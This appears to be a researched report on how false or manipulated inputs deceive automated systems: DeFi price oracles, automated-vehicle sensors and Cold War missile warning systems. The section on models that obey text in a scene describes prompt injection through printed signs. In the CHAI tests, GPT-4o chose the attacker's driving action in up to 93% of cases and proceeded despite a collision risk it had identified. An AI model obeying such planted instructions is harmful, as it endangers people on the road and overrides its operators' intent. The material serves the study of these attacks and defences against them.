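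Suspicion also fell on a trader who finished building a $400 million bet against bitcoin one minute before Trump's post. Even if that trader knew about the tariffs in advance, this would not show that anyone had manipulated the three tokens. Galaxy doubts the story and says the bet was too small to bring down the whole market. It also discloses a financial interest in Binance.

Price data have not settled the matter. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crashes and finds that the October 2025 crash lacked a gradual change in price behaviour that can precede a collapse that starts within the market. That would fit a sudden news shock, but the study warns against inferring a cause from the pattern, because a crash in April 2025 also followed tariff news and did show the change. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance no longer provides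 its detailed liquidation files, so outside researchers cannot easily reconstruct the order of events.

The exchanges were still arguing nearly four months later. According to CoinGecko, the head of the rival exchange OKX blamed a Binance promotion that paid 12% interest on USDe, which he claimed encouraged people to borrow against their USDe repeatedly. Binance's founder called the accusations against his company "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg.

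### Averaging the price over time

The usual defence is to replace the latest price with an average over time. If someone multiplies the price by *k* for a time *d* within an averaging window *T*, the average rises by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)*d*/*T*

The Ethereum blockchain usually adds a batch of transactions every 12 seconds. An attacker has to multiply the price by 151 to double its 30-minute average within that interval. Holding the false price for longer requires a smaller multiple but gives other traders more time to correct it. The table applies the loss formula from Müller and colleagues to a pool with $10 million in dollars, ignoring fees. The last column assumes the attacker has to start again after every correction.

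| Duration of the false price | Multiple needed to double the average | Loss if others correct the price only at the end | Loss if others correct it every 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 151 | $104 million | $104 million |
| 1 minute | 31 | $37 million | $187 million |
| 5 minutes | 7 | $10 million | $256 million |
| 30 minutes | 2 | $1.2 million | $182 million |

Without averaging, the attacker would lose $1.2 million. Averaging multiplies this loss by at least 85 when other traders respond quickly, but hardly increases it when they do not correct the price for half an hour. It is therefore weakest for little-traded tokens such as MNGO. If a price stays at thirteen times its normal level for ten minutes, the 30-minute average still rises to five times that level.

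An attack could cost even less than $104 million. *ACon²* cites research in which attackers reduced the cost of moving an average price by colluding with miners, who chose the order of transactions. An attacker who can reverse the trade before anyone else acts avoids most of the loss, but still needs $113 million for the first purchase. *ACon²* also attributes an attack on the lending platform Inverse Finance to an averaging window that was too short.

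A longer window costs more to manipulate but is slower to reflect a real fall. Five minutes after a genuine drop of 30%, the 30-minute average has fallen only 5%. The collateral for the $78 loan described earlier is now worth $70, but the program values it at $95 and will not liquidate it until more than 14 minutes after the fall. At the five-minute mark, without manipulating anything, anyone can buy identical collateral for $70, borrow $74 against it and keep the $4 difference.

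A lender can close that loophole by using the lower of the latest price and the average price when it makes new loans. Existing loans remain a problem, because using the latest price to decide when to liquidate them would again expose borrowers to brief, false price drops.

### Combining several markets

Another defence is to take the median, or middle value, of prices from several markets. When USDe was at $0.65 on Binance and $0.99 on both Curve and Uniswap, the median was $0.99, unaffected by the drop on Binance. The mean was about $0.88, which is 11% below the price on the other two markets and close to the 14% fall that triggers liquidation under the terms above.

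Medians are less effective when an attacker can afford to move several markets, as Eisenberg did. In 2024 an attacker sold USDe into several of the pools used to calculate a median price on the lending platform UwU Lend. As *Detecting Various DeFi Price Manipulations with LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, this lowered the median and let the attacker borrow far too much.

The formulas from Müller and colleagues show that a median can be cheaper to move than a mean. Suppose five equal pools hold $10 million in dollars between them. Doubling the mean costs $1.2 million, but doubling the median costs only $0.7 million because the attacker needs to move just three pools. A hundredfold rise costs $49 million for the median and about $41 million for the mean, since an attacker can move the mean by concentrating on one pool. The median is therefore most useful against a single market that is badly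 wrong.

If traders quickly remove any price differences between the pools, the cost of manipulating the price depends only on how much money the pools hold. Müller and colleagues propose that this cost should be far greater than anything an attacker could gain from the false price. A platform that accepts a little-traded token can meet that standard only by lending very little against it.

Most large lending platforms use prices from outside the blockchain instead. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) examined price feeds from the provider Chainlink involved in liquidations on the lending platform Aave on 10 October 2025. The ether feed combined reports from 31 participants and was set to update whenever the price moved by 0.5% or an hour passed. It updated 122 times that day and played a part in 258 liquidations. Manipulating such a feed through one small pool would be very difficult, but *ACon²*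 notes that Chainlink's operators have little incentive to cover minor coins, which are the easiest to manipulate.

### Price limits and delays

A lending program can also refuse prices that change too much. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) tested an average price and a rule that suspends the feed when the latest price moves too far from that average. A simulated attacker sold 50 ETH into a pool and lowered the pool's ETH price by 56%, to $889, but the average stayed close to the original price. By the formula from Müller and colleagues, the pool held only about 100 ETH, so the experiment shows that the rule can work but not how well it would protect a large market.

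A price feed that cannot report below a set minimum can cause losses when a fall is real. In May 2022 the feed for the cryptocurrency Luna stopped at its minimum of about 11 cents while the market price kept falling. Borrowers pledged nearly worthless Luna as collateral at the 11-cent price and left the lending platform Venus with a loss of about $11 million.

Fixed prices carry a similar risk. According to Galaxy, Aave avoided liquidating loans backed by USDe in October 2025 because it had fixed the token's price to that of USDT, another dollar token. Binance later added a soft minimum price for USDe to its index. Galaxy objects that such measures replace the risk of a brief false price with the risk that the token's issuer fails. If the issuer failed, a program with a fixed price would keep lending against the token as if it had held its value.

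Delaying liquidation gives a false price time to recover. The index errors on Binance lasted about 39 minutes, so a 40-minute wait could have prevented many of the forced sales. But the lender in the earlier example has a cushion of only 9% once a loan reaches the liquidation level. According to Galaxy, ether was down about 13% by 21:20 on 10 October, half an hour after the tariff news. A fall of that size during the wait would leave the lender with a loss.

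Lenders may also face delays they did not choose. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) argues that price errors and failed liquidations are likely to coincide with market stress, when networks are congested and the incentive to manipulate prices is greatest. It presents this as plausible but does not measure it, because doing so would require detailed records of past incidents.

Lenders can guard against manipulated prices by delaying new loans. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) recommends a minimum waiting period so that an attacker cannot use a manipulated price immediately. If Mango had made large borrowers wait a few hours, MNGO's price would probably have fallen back before Eisenberg could withdraw anything. Most honest borrowers lose little by waiting that long, whereas a lender that waits to sell falling collateral can lose money every minute.

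## False objects and signs shown to automated vehicles

An automated car may have a fraction of a second to respond to a person in the road. Anyone nearby can alter the scene its cameras and other sensors detect, for example by putting up a sign or projecting an image. Researchers have used such methods to make cars stop for objects that were not there and fail to detect real ones.

### Why a car acts on a few frames

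Software can mistake a shadow for a person in a single frame (one camera image), so designers could require an object to appear in several frames before the car brakes. How long it is worth waiting depends on the harm from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the object is real, *H* the harm from hitting it and *S* the harm from a needless stop. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake when

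*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*)

If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, an automated car should brake even when the chance that the pedestrian is real is only 0.1%. A car designed this way will sometimes brake for nothing, and an attacker does not need a very convincing image to make it brake.

Needless braking is also dangerous, mainly for the people in the car behind. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard to a stop, the second avoids a collision only if its driver reacts in less time than the time gap between the cars. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car in front.

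At 30 metres a second, about motorway speed, a car whose camera takes 30 frames a second travels one metre between frames. Waiting for an object to appear in ten consecutive frames therefore takes a third of a second, during which the car travels 10 metres. The last column of the table assumes that the object first appears 60 metres ahead and that the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. It ignores all other delays.

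| Frames required | Time | Distance travelled | Speed on reaching the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 3 metres | Stops in time |
| 10 | 0.33 seconds | 10 metres | 36 km/h |
| 15 | 0.5 seconds | 15 metres | 48 km/h |
| 30 | 1 second | 30 metres | 74 km/h |

If the same object came into view at 150 metres, even the longest of these waits would leave enough room to stop. A designer can therefore require more frames for distant objects than for close ones.

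A strict rule also makes the car miss real objects. If the software detects a pedestrian in 95% of frames, and its errors are independent, a rule that requires detection in ten frames out of ten will accept the pedestrian only 60% of the time. Requiring at least eight raises this to 99%. Either rule works well against random errors that last a frame or two, but not against an image an attacker can leave in place.

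### The phantom experiments of 2020

In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that a false image could affect commercial driver-assistance systems in less than a second. They use "phantom" to mean a depthless image produced by a projector or screen. They tested the Tesla Model X, whose Autopilot steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, and the Mobileye 630, a camera system that only warns the driver.

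The researchers first projected stop signs onto a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla. Each sign appeared for between one and 24 frames of a video that ran at 24 frames a second. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 ms, or about ten frames. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising a Wired article, gives a figure of 125 ms for the Mobileye system. The project's website gives the same figure for the Tesla, but this conflicts with the team's own papers.

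They then tested Autopilot on closed roads, where a projected pedestrian made the Tesla slow from 18 to 14 miles per hour (29 to 23 km/h). *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes another test, in which a television stood in for a digital billboard. The team inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye system issued false notifications in similar tests.

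The ten-frame rule would not have prevented that stop, because a camera taking 30 frames a second would have captured the sign in about 15 frames. Under a rule strict enough to reject it, a car at motorway speed would travel more than 15 metres before responding to a real sign. The attacker could also show the false sign for longer, though people would be more likely to notice it. Some false images are meant to last. The experimental design in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a projector that keeps false lane lines on a test track for eight seconds.

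Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, a detector that looks for other evidence of a fake instead of counting frames. One small neural network checks whether the location is plausible for a road sign, and another checks whether the surface looks like a sign rather than bricks or leaves. A third examines brightness, and a fourth estimates depth from how the picture shifts as the car moves. A final network combines the results. In tests, the detector caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting a genuine sign. It took 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics processor, compared with 333 ms for the ten-frame rule.

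The detector's true false alarm rate may be higher than the zero measured in the test. Some of the 5,108 test images showed phantoms, but even if all had shown genuine signs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,700. A car that ignored one genuine stop sign in 1,700 would be dangerous. The researchers had also adjusted the detector to produce no false alarms. The genuine signs came from night drives in a city, so the result may not hold in daylight.

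False road signs printed in advertisements avoid some of these checks because they do not glow like projections and stay in view as long as the advertisement does. *bAdvertisement* (2022) showed that a Mobileye 630 PRO recognized such signs as real. The study also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved.

Other groups published phantom detectors in 2024, including PhaDe and DeGhost. The Tesla tests used hardware versions 2.5 and 3, so they do not show how Tesla's current cars would respond.

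### Tests of commercial sign recognition

Most attacks on sign recognition have targeted research software rather than complete cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published methods on four commercial car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Each method uses stickers to stop software from detecting a real sign. Without access to the cars' software, the team designed the stickers using two publicly available types of model. They tested stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs in 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, with three runs of each.

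In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model, the attack worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the gap. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models kept the sign in memory in every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

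This memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. Suppose a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack works at each one with probability *a*. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work every time, while a false sign needs only one detection:

chance of hiding a real sign = *a*ⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If a vehicle has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack works half the time on each, a real sign stays hidden in 0.1% of cases and a false sign registers in 99.9%. Real detections are not independent, so the gap will usually be smaller. Using their own model of the effect, Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time.

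A phantom stop sign that a car detects for half a second might therefore stay in its memory until the car passes the billboard. This is an inference, and Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars.

Memory also cannot fully explain the low success rate. All six attacks failed on the one car model that did not store signs in memory, while the car model on which an attack succeeded did store them. The cars' software may have differed too much from the models used to design the stickers. The team drove at only 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine and judged success by the dashboard display, so the results do not show how a car would behave at higher speeds.

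Confirmation over several frames still makes some attacks harder. Zhou, Lou and Tan lit a sign with flickering light to create stripes that a camera records but people cannot see. They point out that such an attack is a threat only if the software misreads the sign consistently over consecutive frames, so they had to build a system that adjusts the timing of the light to the camera and the moving car. This is much harder than putting up a poster.

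### False laser returns at speed

A laser sensor, or lidar, measures distance by timing the reflections of its own light pulses. An attacker can send it other pulses to create points where there is no object or to mask the reflections from a real one. In earlier experiments, the targeted sensors had been stationary or moving at up to 5 km/h.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested LiDAR spoofing on a private road at up to 60 km/h. Their roadside equipment tracked a sensor on the roof of an approaching car from about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The attack did not become less successful as the car's speed increased.

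A second sensor marks its pulses so that it can recognise them. The test showed no effect at 20 to 30 metres from an attack designed for such sensors. The attack had a success rate of 50%, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack. Beyond 50 metres, the software always detected the pedestrian without the attack and never did with it.

A person drove the car in these tests, so the missed detections had no effect on its movement. In a separate low-speed test, an older version of Autoware, the open-source driving system, controlled a vehicle that detected objects with a laser sensor. The vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h during the attack. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

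Creating the false wall required an older sensor with a predictable scanning pattern. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents this attack but not the hiding attack. Hiding an object replaces the real reflections with a distinctive random pattern, which Sato and colleagues think software could recognise fairly easily. A car could then treat that part of the road as unseen rather than empty. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) continues this work and includes methods of detecting the attacks.

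### Models that obey text in a scene

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a language model that also reads images, to choose the next action. The model can read any text in the camera image, so an attacker can try to give it instructions with a printed sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the action the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

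| Test | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving images not used to design the sign | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In the robot tests, a second small vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a collision risk but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition. In a flight simulation, a sign also caused a drone to land on a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

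The attacker in these tests knew the model's task and instructions and could try out signs on it beforehand. The robot-car results come from photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so they measure the model's commands rather than collisions. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) criticizes most such work, including *CHAI*, for testing a model's answers to questions about images rather than its control of a machine. Both models are also well behind the current frontier, though a model that reads text better would not necessarily drive more safely.

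Waiting for more camera frames would not help against a fixed sign, because the sign would appear in those frames too. In one scenario in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), a misleading pattern on a bus shelter comes into view when the car is 30 metres from a crossing, and the car has to decide what to do by the time it is 10 metres away. At 30 km/h, the pattern would be visible for 2.4 seconds before that point, or 72 frames at 30 frames a second.

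Other defences take time or remove information the car needs. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three on sorting robots. Warning the model in its instructions was 75% to 100% effective, and adding a second verification step was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text in the image was 100% effective, but a car has to read speed limits and detour signs. The verification step also adds delay, which may be what an attacker wants. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text that causes harm by making a robot's model reason for too long.

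### How close the tests come to real driving

| Test | Setting | Speed | What controlled the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian, Nassi and colleagues | Closed road | 29 km/h | Tesla Autopilot |
| Stickers on signs, Wang and colleagues | Rooftop car park | 8 km/h | A driver; researchers checked the display |
| Hidden pedestrian, Sato and colleagues | Private road | Up to 60 km/h | A driver; researchers checked the detections |
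| Hidden car and false wall, Sato and colleagues | Private road | 5 and 15 km/h | Autoware |
| Robot car, Burbano and colleagues | Laboratory | Not given | Nothing; the model gave commands for photographs |
| Drone landing, Burbano and colleagues | Simulation | Not given | Vision-language model |

None of these tests combined motorway speed with a vehicle that made its own decisions, for safety reasons. The two laser experiments together come closest, since one shows that the attack works at 60 km/h and the other shows that missed detections can cause a crash. However, the vehicle that crashed used an old open-source system, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

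### When the sensors disagree

Cameras, radar and laser sensors work in different ways, so a false image should not fool all three. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose each of the three can detect a given object:

| Rule | To create a false object, an attacker must deceive | To hide a real object, an attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if any sensor detects it | One sensor | All three |
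| Brake if at least two detect it | Two | Two |
| Brake only if all three detect it | All three | One |

A rule that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. The phantom tests suggest that Tesla's system was close to the first rule, because the Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors should have shown that the pedestrian had no depth. Nassi and colleagues believe this reflects a "better safe than sorry" policy. The policy is reasonable, since hitting a pedestrian is much worse than stopping for nothing, but it means that an attacker can sometimes make the car brake by deceiving only the camera.

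Real systems usually combine sensor data in more complicated ways, and one sensor may have much more influence than the others. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, finds that several of the ways false laser returns could lead to a collision depend on the laser sensor dominating the combined result. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five methods of combining a camera with radar. Moderate disturbances to the camera images alone severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates. Because adding radar was not enough to protect these systems, the study recommends estimating each sensor's current reliability and checking whether the sensors agree.

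Signs are harder to check than obstacles because only the camera can read them. If a billboard displays a false stop sign, a laser sensor would detect a solid object but could not show that the sign is false. A stored map of road signs could expose the fake, since an attacker at the roadside cannot change the map, but it might also lead the car to ignore a genuine temporary sign at roadworks.

Disagreements between sensors are most dangerous when little time is left to resolve them. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second needs about 56 metres to stop. If its camera first detects a pedestrian at 60 metres and its laser sensor detects nothing, the car has to start braking within 125 ms, or about four frames. Missile warning crews have minutes to compare satellite and radar reports. The car's designers have to decide in advance what it will do if the sensors still disagree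 when time runs out.

The car can also brake gently while it checks. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second during the ten-frame wait and then brakes hard, it reaches the pedestrian at 22 km/h instead of 36 km/h. If the pedestrian turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only about 4 km/h, which gives the driver behind much more time to react than an emergency stop would. Sato and colleagues also suggest slowing down when a sensor seems unreliable. Gentle braking limits the harm from a hidden object, but an attacker could still obstruct traffic by repeatedly making the sensors disagree.

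## False missile warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Unlike an automated car, a missile warning crew has time to telephone other command posts about an alarm. In 1979 and 1980, American command posts received false warnings of Soviet attacks, and in 1983 a Soviet command post received a false warning of an American one. The data were corrupted by accident, not manipulated to deceive the crews. People recognised each alarm as false before anyone launched a weapon. They relied on different kinds of evidence, some of which an adversary could have faked much more easily than the rest.

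### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile in flight. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. NORAD's computers combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's, its backup in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

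Those three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from new coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles. A duty officer could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

Officers discussed unclear signals in conference calls at three levels. Duty officers held a missile display conference first. If there seemed to be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, another 147 about signals that might have meant a threat to North America, and only four threat assessment conferences.

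The table shows how much time each kind of sensor left. The figures come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records.

| Event | Time left before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect a land-based missile | 25–30 minutes |
| Northern radars detect the same missile | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars of the 1960s detect a missile from a nearby submarine | 3–7 minutes |

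The president would have had an estimated three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Radar took 10 to 15 minutes to confirm a satellite warning of land-based missiles, which still left enough time for that decision. For a missile launched from a nearby submarine, the confirmation and the decision had to fit into the same few minutes.

### Test data in the live system, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software on the computers that processed real warnings. A simulated attack passed into the live system, which sent it to the other command posts. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident in a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom,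 1979).

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not match the direct data from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a page on an Air Force history site, reports that NORAD took eight minutes after the test data appeared to assess that no attack was under way. A later publication by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

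Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none had, while the Union of Concerned Scientists claims that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to military records, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

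NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get one because there was no money for it. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test centre for $16 million, according to Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). Nobody managed to reproduce the exact failure.

This alarm is probably the closest of the three to what a skilled adversary would produce. Military exercise planners want their simulated attack to look real, so the staff could not reject it on its appearance alone. They needed data from outside the computer that displayed it.

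### A faulty chip, June 1980

Seven months later, the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other posts produced false data. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from records that disagree on several points. The times are US Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
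| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a missile |
| About 2:29 | SAC's display clears; crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
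| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own displays were correct, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

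According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and they differed from post to post. At one point a display showed 220 missiles as having already hit the United States.

The alert still lasted 33 minutes, longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer used the threat assessment conference to end the incident and inform everyone. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls this explanation far too generous, because NORAD had already assessed the information as false at 2:40. The conference also set off other procedures, including the departure of the Pacific command plane, which stayed in the air for several hours.

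On 6 June, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to look for the fault, and the false warnings returned. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup post's showed 2,020. SAC again had its crews start their engines, although the first failure had happened only three days earlier. After three and a half minutes, NORAD formally denied that there was an attack, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO lists the incident as a threat assessment conference. That seems to be a mistake, since the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts it below that level.

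One of the best-known stories about these alarms probably also dates from June 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and so does the missile count, which contains only twos and zeros.

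NORAD removed the missile numbers from its test message, added software to check outgoing messages and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. That comparison would probably have kept the crews from starting their engines on 3 June.

But the explanation has gaps. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. A chip that inserts twos also does not explain the 6 missiles on 6 June or the 9,000 that appeared briefly on the backup post's display on 28 May.

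Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the engines because bombers have only minutes to escape and the step is easy to reverse. The same reasoning applies to a car that brakes gently while it checks whether an obstacle is real. But the other side may notice the precaution. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with one of their own, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

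The two senators concluded that the country had not come close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irreversible step. But GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors might have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. This is a fair objection to the senators' view, because the night was quiet and the crews had no other reason to expect an attack.

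### Five missiles, 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker outside Moscow that monitored Soviet warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system indicated a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov later recalled that his screen "turned bright red", according to RFE/RL. His orders were to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported this one as false, by most accounts within about five minutes.

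Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. He thought the United States would begin a war with a barrage rather than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected real missiles only minutes after the satellites did, so this was weak evidence at first. Petrov therefore had to rely mainly on his own judgement. According to press accounts quoted by the National Security Archive, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

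People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits his decision with preventing a retaliatory attack that could have led to large-scale nuclear war. Tension was high, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

The other view is that the Soviet system would have stopped the error at a later stage. The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. Soviet plans at the time were to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If everyone had believed the warning, it could have led to a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but launched nothing. There seems to be no public record of any Soviet forces going on alert that night.

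The second account describes the procedure more convincingly, though nobody can know what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. He deserves credit on either account, because he rejected the computer's warning when he could not be sure it was wrong. He later received a reprimand for errors in his logbook.

Petrov's reasoning from the small number of missiles would not have helped in November 1979, when the display showed hundreds. It would also fail against an adversary who knew about it and could fake a larger attack.

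### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American system was designed around a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires confirming an attack with two sensors that work on different physical principles. Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket flame to an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a missile's radar echo. In 1960, radar echoes from the moon caused a false warning in Greenland, but the moon does not give off the heat of a rocket motor.

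A simple calculation shows how strong the rule can be. Suppose the satellites give *r*₁ serious false alarms a year, the radars give *r*₂, and a radar alarm counts as confirmation if it comes within a time *w* after a satellite alarm. If the two kinds of alarm are independent, then

false confirmations a year ≈ *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *w* + *c*

where *c* is the number of faults a year that affect both reports at once. With 50 false alarms a year from each, a window of ten minutes and no shared faults, a false confirmation happens about once in 21 years. If just one in a hundred satellite alarms comes from a fault that also falsifies the radar report, it happens about once in two years. At that point shared faults cause over 90% of the false confirmations, and better sensors would hardly help.

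Both American alarms came from shared equipment. In 1979 one piece of software could display detections that no sensor had made. In 1980 one chip could produce false warnings of missiles launched from both submarines and land. The crews recognized both alarms as false because some of their data bypassed the faulty part.

A direct line to a sensor does not protect against false data that enter at the sensor's end. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive describes a case in which an operator's error caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake. If it hadn't, a second connection to the same station would have carried the same false data, and only data from another kind of sensor could have contradicted them.

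The rule also fails when the second sensor is slower than the missile. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined a conference call about a radar on the West Coast. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. A five-minute check would have used all the time that seemed to remain. Odom told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

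Sensors can also correctly agree that a missile has been launched when it poses no threat. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands led to a threat assessment conference because one missile's possible path reached North America. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive shows that the conference ended five minutes later, once officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In 1995 Russia went on high alert over a Norwegian research rocket. Both launches were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed them, and the crews would still have needed to know where the rockets were going.

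Finally, a strict version of the rule makes an attack easier to hide, because an adversary has to disable only one kind of sensor to cause a delay. A car that brakes only when all its sensors agree has the same weakness. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews of 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that began with planted false data, but they left the question open.

### Artificial intelligence in warning and command

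Governments say little about how they use AI in nuclear warning, and their public statements mostly describe supporting tasks, such as sorting sensor data and preparing information for commanders. General Anthony Cotton, who then headed SAC's successor, US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help people make decisions but must never make the decisions itself.

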